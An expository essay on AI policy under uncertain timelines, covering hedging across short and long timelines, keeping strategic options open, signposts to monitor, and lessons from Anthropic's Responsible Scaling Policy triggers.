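Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing uncertainty. The first is to pick whichever credible date they find convenient, which he compares to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the experts to agree, since they may not do so until it is too late for anything but a crude response. In a later version of the volcano example, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, and should also start earthworks to divert the lava in case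 it has ten years.

Ord accepts that work on short timelines is neglected and that society is least ready for AI that arrives early, so he wants governments, universities and civil society to do more of this work. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk are betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, though he says it is hard to know everything they are working on.

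Work aimed at later dates has to allow for large changes in the world. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies might have replaced today's AI leaders after a market crash, China might have built a stronger chip industry in response to export controls, and unemployment might have made strict AI laws popular. Plans that rely on particular companies or officials would lose much of their value, while some that look hopeless today might become possible.

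A longer wait also gives slow projects time to grow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. But his examples are successes, and many new organisations and research fields never grow, so people should consider that risk as well as the risk that AI arrives first.

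Under the assumptions of Ord's book example, a slow project must be 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one to make up for a 20% chance that AI arrives first. It must be twice as valuable if the chance is 50%, and five times as valuable if it is 80%. Someone who expects AI much sooner than Ord does can still justify a slow project, but only if it is exceptionally valuable.

### Why a field's mix differs from one person's choice

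People have different opportunities, so they shouldn't all copy the field's ideal mix. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd contrasts a new graduate with a senior government official. The official can influence policy this year, while the graduate may need several years of training to have much influence. Both can specialise if others cover the dates they neglect.

Diminishing returns are another reason for the field to divide its effort between scenarios. Suppose short timelines have a 60% chance and long ones 40%, and in each case the benefit grows with the square root of the number of people who prepared for it. If everyone prepares for short timelines, the expected benefit is 0.6, where 1 is the benefit when everyone has prepared for the case that occurs. The best split puts about 69% of people on short timelines and 31% on long ones, which raises the expected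 benefit to 0.72. Someone deciding where to work therefore needs to consider what everyone else is doing as well as the probabilities.

One reader of Ord's essay agreed with him about broad timelines but thought most people should still focus on short ones, because work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, and the reverse is less likely. This argument is good for techniques that monitor AI systems, which developers could keep improving, but weaker for a campaign built around one minister, who may be out of office by 2030. Funders could test the claim by recording when each project should start to work and what value would remain five years later.

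### Paying to keep a switch open

Some strategies are much easier to leave than others. The 2024 comparison that produced the heat map of Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium also covers how a government could move between these strategies.

| Starting strategy | Possible switches | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative Development** | To a moratorium, by tightening limits on the most advanced models, or to a national race | Rivals that don't cooperate may catch up in the meantime |
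| **Strategic Advantage** | To cooperation or a moratorium, both with great difficulty | Racing destroys trust, and arms races are hard to de-escalate |
| **Global Moratorium** | To cooperation, but probably not to a race | AI may advance suddenly if chips kept improving during the halt |

This favours starting with cooperation when nobody knows how hard alignment is. A government that starts by cooperating can tighten the rules if alignment turns out to be hard, whereas one that starts by racing would have to persuade its rivals that it no longer wanted to win.

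A moratorium can also keep choices open if states plan how to end it. They could lift the limits gradually. Ord suggests also restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment, so that less unused computing power builds up. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. That default makes an accidental restart less likely but raises the risk that a temporary ban becomes permanent.

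A policy that scores lower now can be the better choice if it lets the government switch policies later. Suppose a national race scores 60 and cooperation scores 55. Cooperation preserves the chance of moving to a moratorium, which would add 20 points if alignment proved hard, while the race removes that chance. If *q* is the probability that the government will need to switch and manage to do so, cooperation's expected score is 55 + 20*q*, which is higher than 60 when *q* is above one quarter.

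*q* is easy to overestimate because several things have to go right. If there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, a 70% chance that clear evidence then arrives in time, and a 60% chance that the government acts on it, *q* is only 21%. Cooperation is then worth 59.2 points, slightly less than the race, so the option may not be worth having if nobody has prepared to use it. If officials draft the necessary law in advance and this raises the chance of action to 80%, *q* rises to 28% and cooperation is worth 60.6 points.

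### Building capacity before writing strict rules

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a first step of this kind. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but would hire experts, require companies to report on their most advanced models, protect whistleblowers and set up audits. Building such institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI has arrived to start. Regulations tend to be hard to change, so an early mistake can close off better choices.

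Winter and Bullock illustrate the danger of rigid rules with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an advanced model whose base model apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. They would let an agency update such definitions, because changing a figure in a statute requires a new law.

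They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That argument could justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. A government with enough money would still be short of skilled staff and legislators' time.

Bullock (2026) accepts that the approach won't go far enough for people who think strict rules are already justified, and concedes to libertarians that governments might misuse their new powers. Time is a more pressing difficulty in late 2026. Winter and Bullock say preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. A government that accepts the November forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 may be close to that point, and delaying rules for several more years would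 then remove choices instead of preserving them.

### What to watch

Planners who keep a choice open need signposts, which are observable developments that show which cell the world is moving towards. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking five areas.

| Area | What to measure | What progress would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Results on problems unlike the training data | Whether current methods can reason well enough to reach AGI |
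| Automated AI research | Share of research tasks AI does, and its part in new ideas | Whether AI could greatly accelerate its own development |
| Economic use | Productivity and how deeply firms adopt AI | How far economic change lags behind capability |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Whether scaling is reaching diminishing returns |
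| Security-sensitive skills | Performance in cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether AI can carry out dangerous tasks as well as describe them |

Several of these signposts moved quickly in 2026. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below experts, but AI had largely solved it by September. They also judged that models had considerable knowledge of sensitive subjects but limited ability to carry out complex operations. By April, Winter and Bullock were citing reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Effects on the whole economy have been much smaller, so an official who watched only productivity statistics would have missed most of the change.

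Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they prefer frequent checks on several imperfect indicators. The best evidence about automated research is inside AI companies, which may not want to publish it unless their competitors do too. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that governments or industry agreements could set common standards for sharing it.

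Different policies would also rely on different evidence. Security rules should respond to a model's capabilities before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. This requires access to unreleased models, and officials should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Economic policy can follow slower evidence, such as job losses, while support for research needs no trigger. But waiting for job losses could fail if AI displaced a large part of the workforce within months, because retraining is little use when few new jobs exist.

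Sarma and colleagues warn against tying signposts to automatic responses. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend triggers that prompt a government to reassess its plan instead of committing it to a particular action. This avoids locking in a bad response, but officials who dislike the conclusion can keep reassessing until it is too late to act.

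### What happened to Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic tried stronger commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set capability levels in advance and required stricter safeguards when a model reached them. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place, it was supposed to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger.

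When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, it said the triggers had made it build better safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The filters were part of a stricter standard that it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

But the thresholds proved much harder to judge than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but federal action didn't follow.

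The rewritten policy dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that structure.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* why the old trigger was weak. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt costly safeguards or stop, so the company had a reason not to make the declaration. A footnote also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. They still worry that the company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others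 will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

Thresholds can still be ambiguous. The February policy set one for AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is very close to that threshold, and its plausible range extends well to either side. The estimate and the policy may also use different baselines. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

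Anthropic's experience supports using advance commitments for safeguards that one organisation can afford and control. It gives much less support to triggers that require a company to stop while its rivals continue. A law that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive pressure to continue, and an independent evaluator would have less reason than the company to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

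### Setting the points for revision

A trigger also has to come early enough to act on. If evaluators need three months to confirm a result and a legislature needs nine to pass an emergency law, the signpost must appear at least twelve months before the danger. If takeoff lasted six months, a Superhuman AI Researcher would appear too late to serve as a signpost. AI doing half of all AI research might be early enough, although nobody knows how long the remaining steps would take.

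A government could turn the invented score table into a plan like this one.

| Measure | Start now | When to revise | Planned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation capacity** | Hire testers and give them power to delay releases | Companies use new models internally for more than three months before release | Extend inspections to internal use |
| **Pause readiness** | Draft the law and test the monitoring | Independent evaluators estimate that AI does half of AI research | Put the law to a vote |
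| **Cooperative regulation** | Open negotiations on shared safety rules | No agreement on inspections by the end of 2027 | Move most of the staff to pause readiness |
| **Support for workers** | Build the payment system | AI-related job losses rise for two quarters running | Increase payments |

The negotiations have a deadline because a lack of progress may never force anyone to reconsider them. The other measures should be reviewed regularly too, perhaps every three months while forecasts are changing this quickly. For a dangerous capability, the government can also decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. It might require temporary safeguards whenever a developer can't show within 60 days that its model is below the threshold, and lift them if later tests show that it is.
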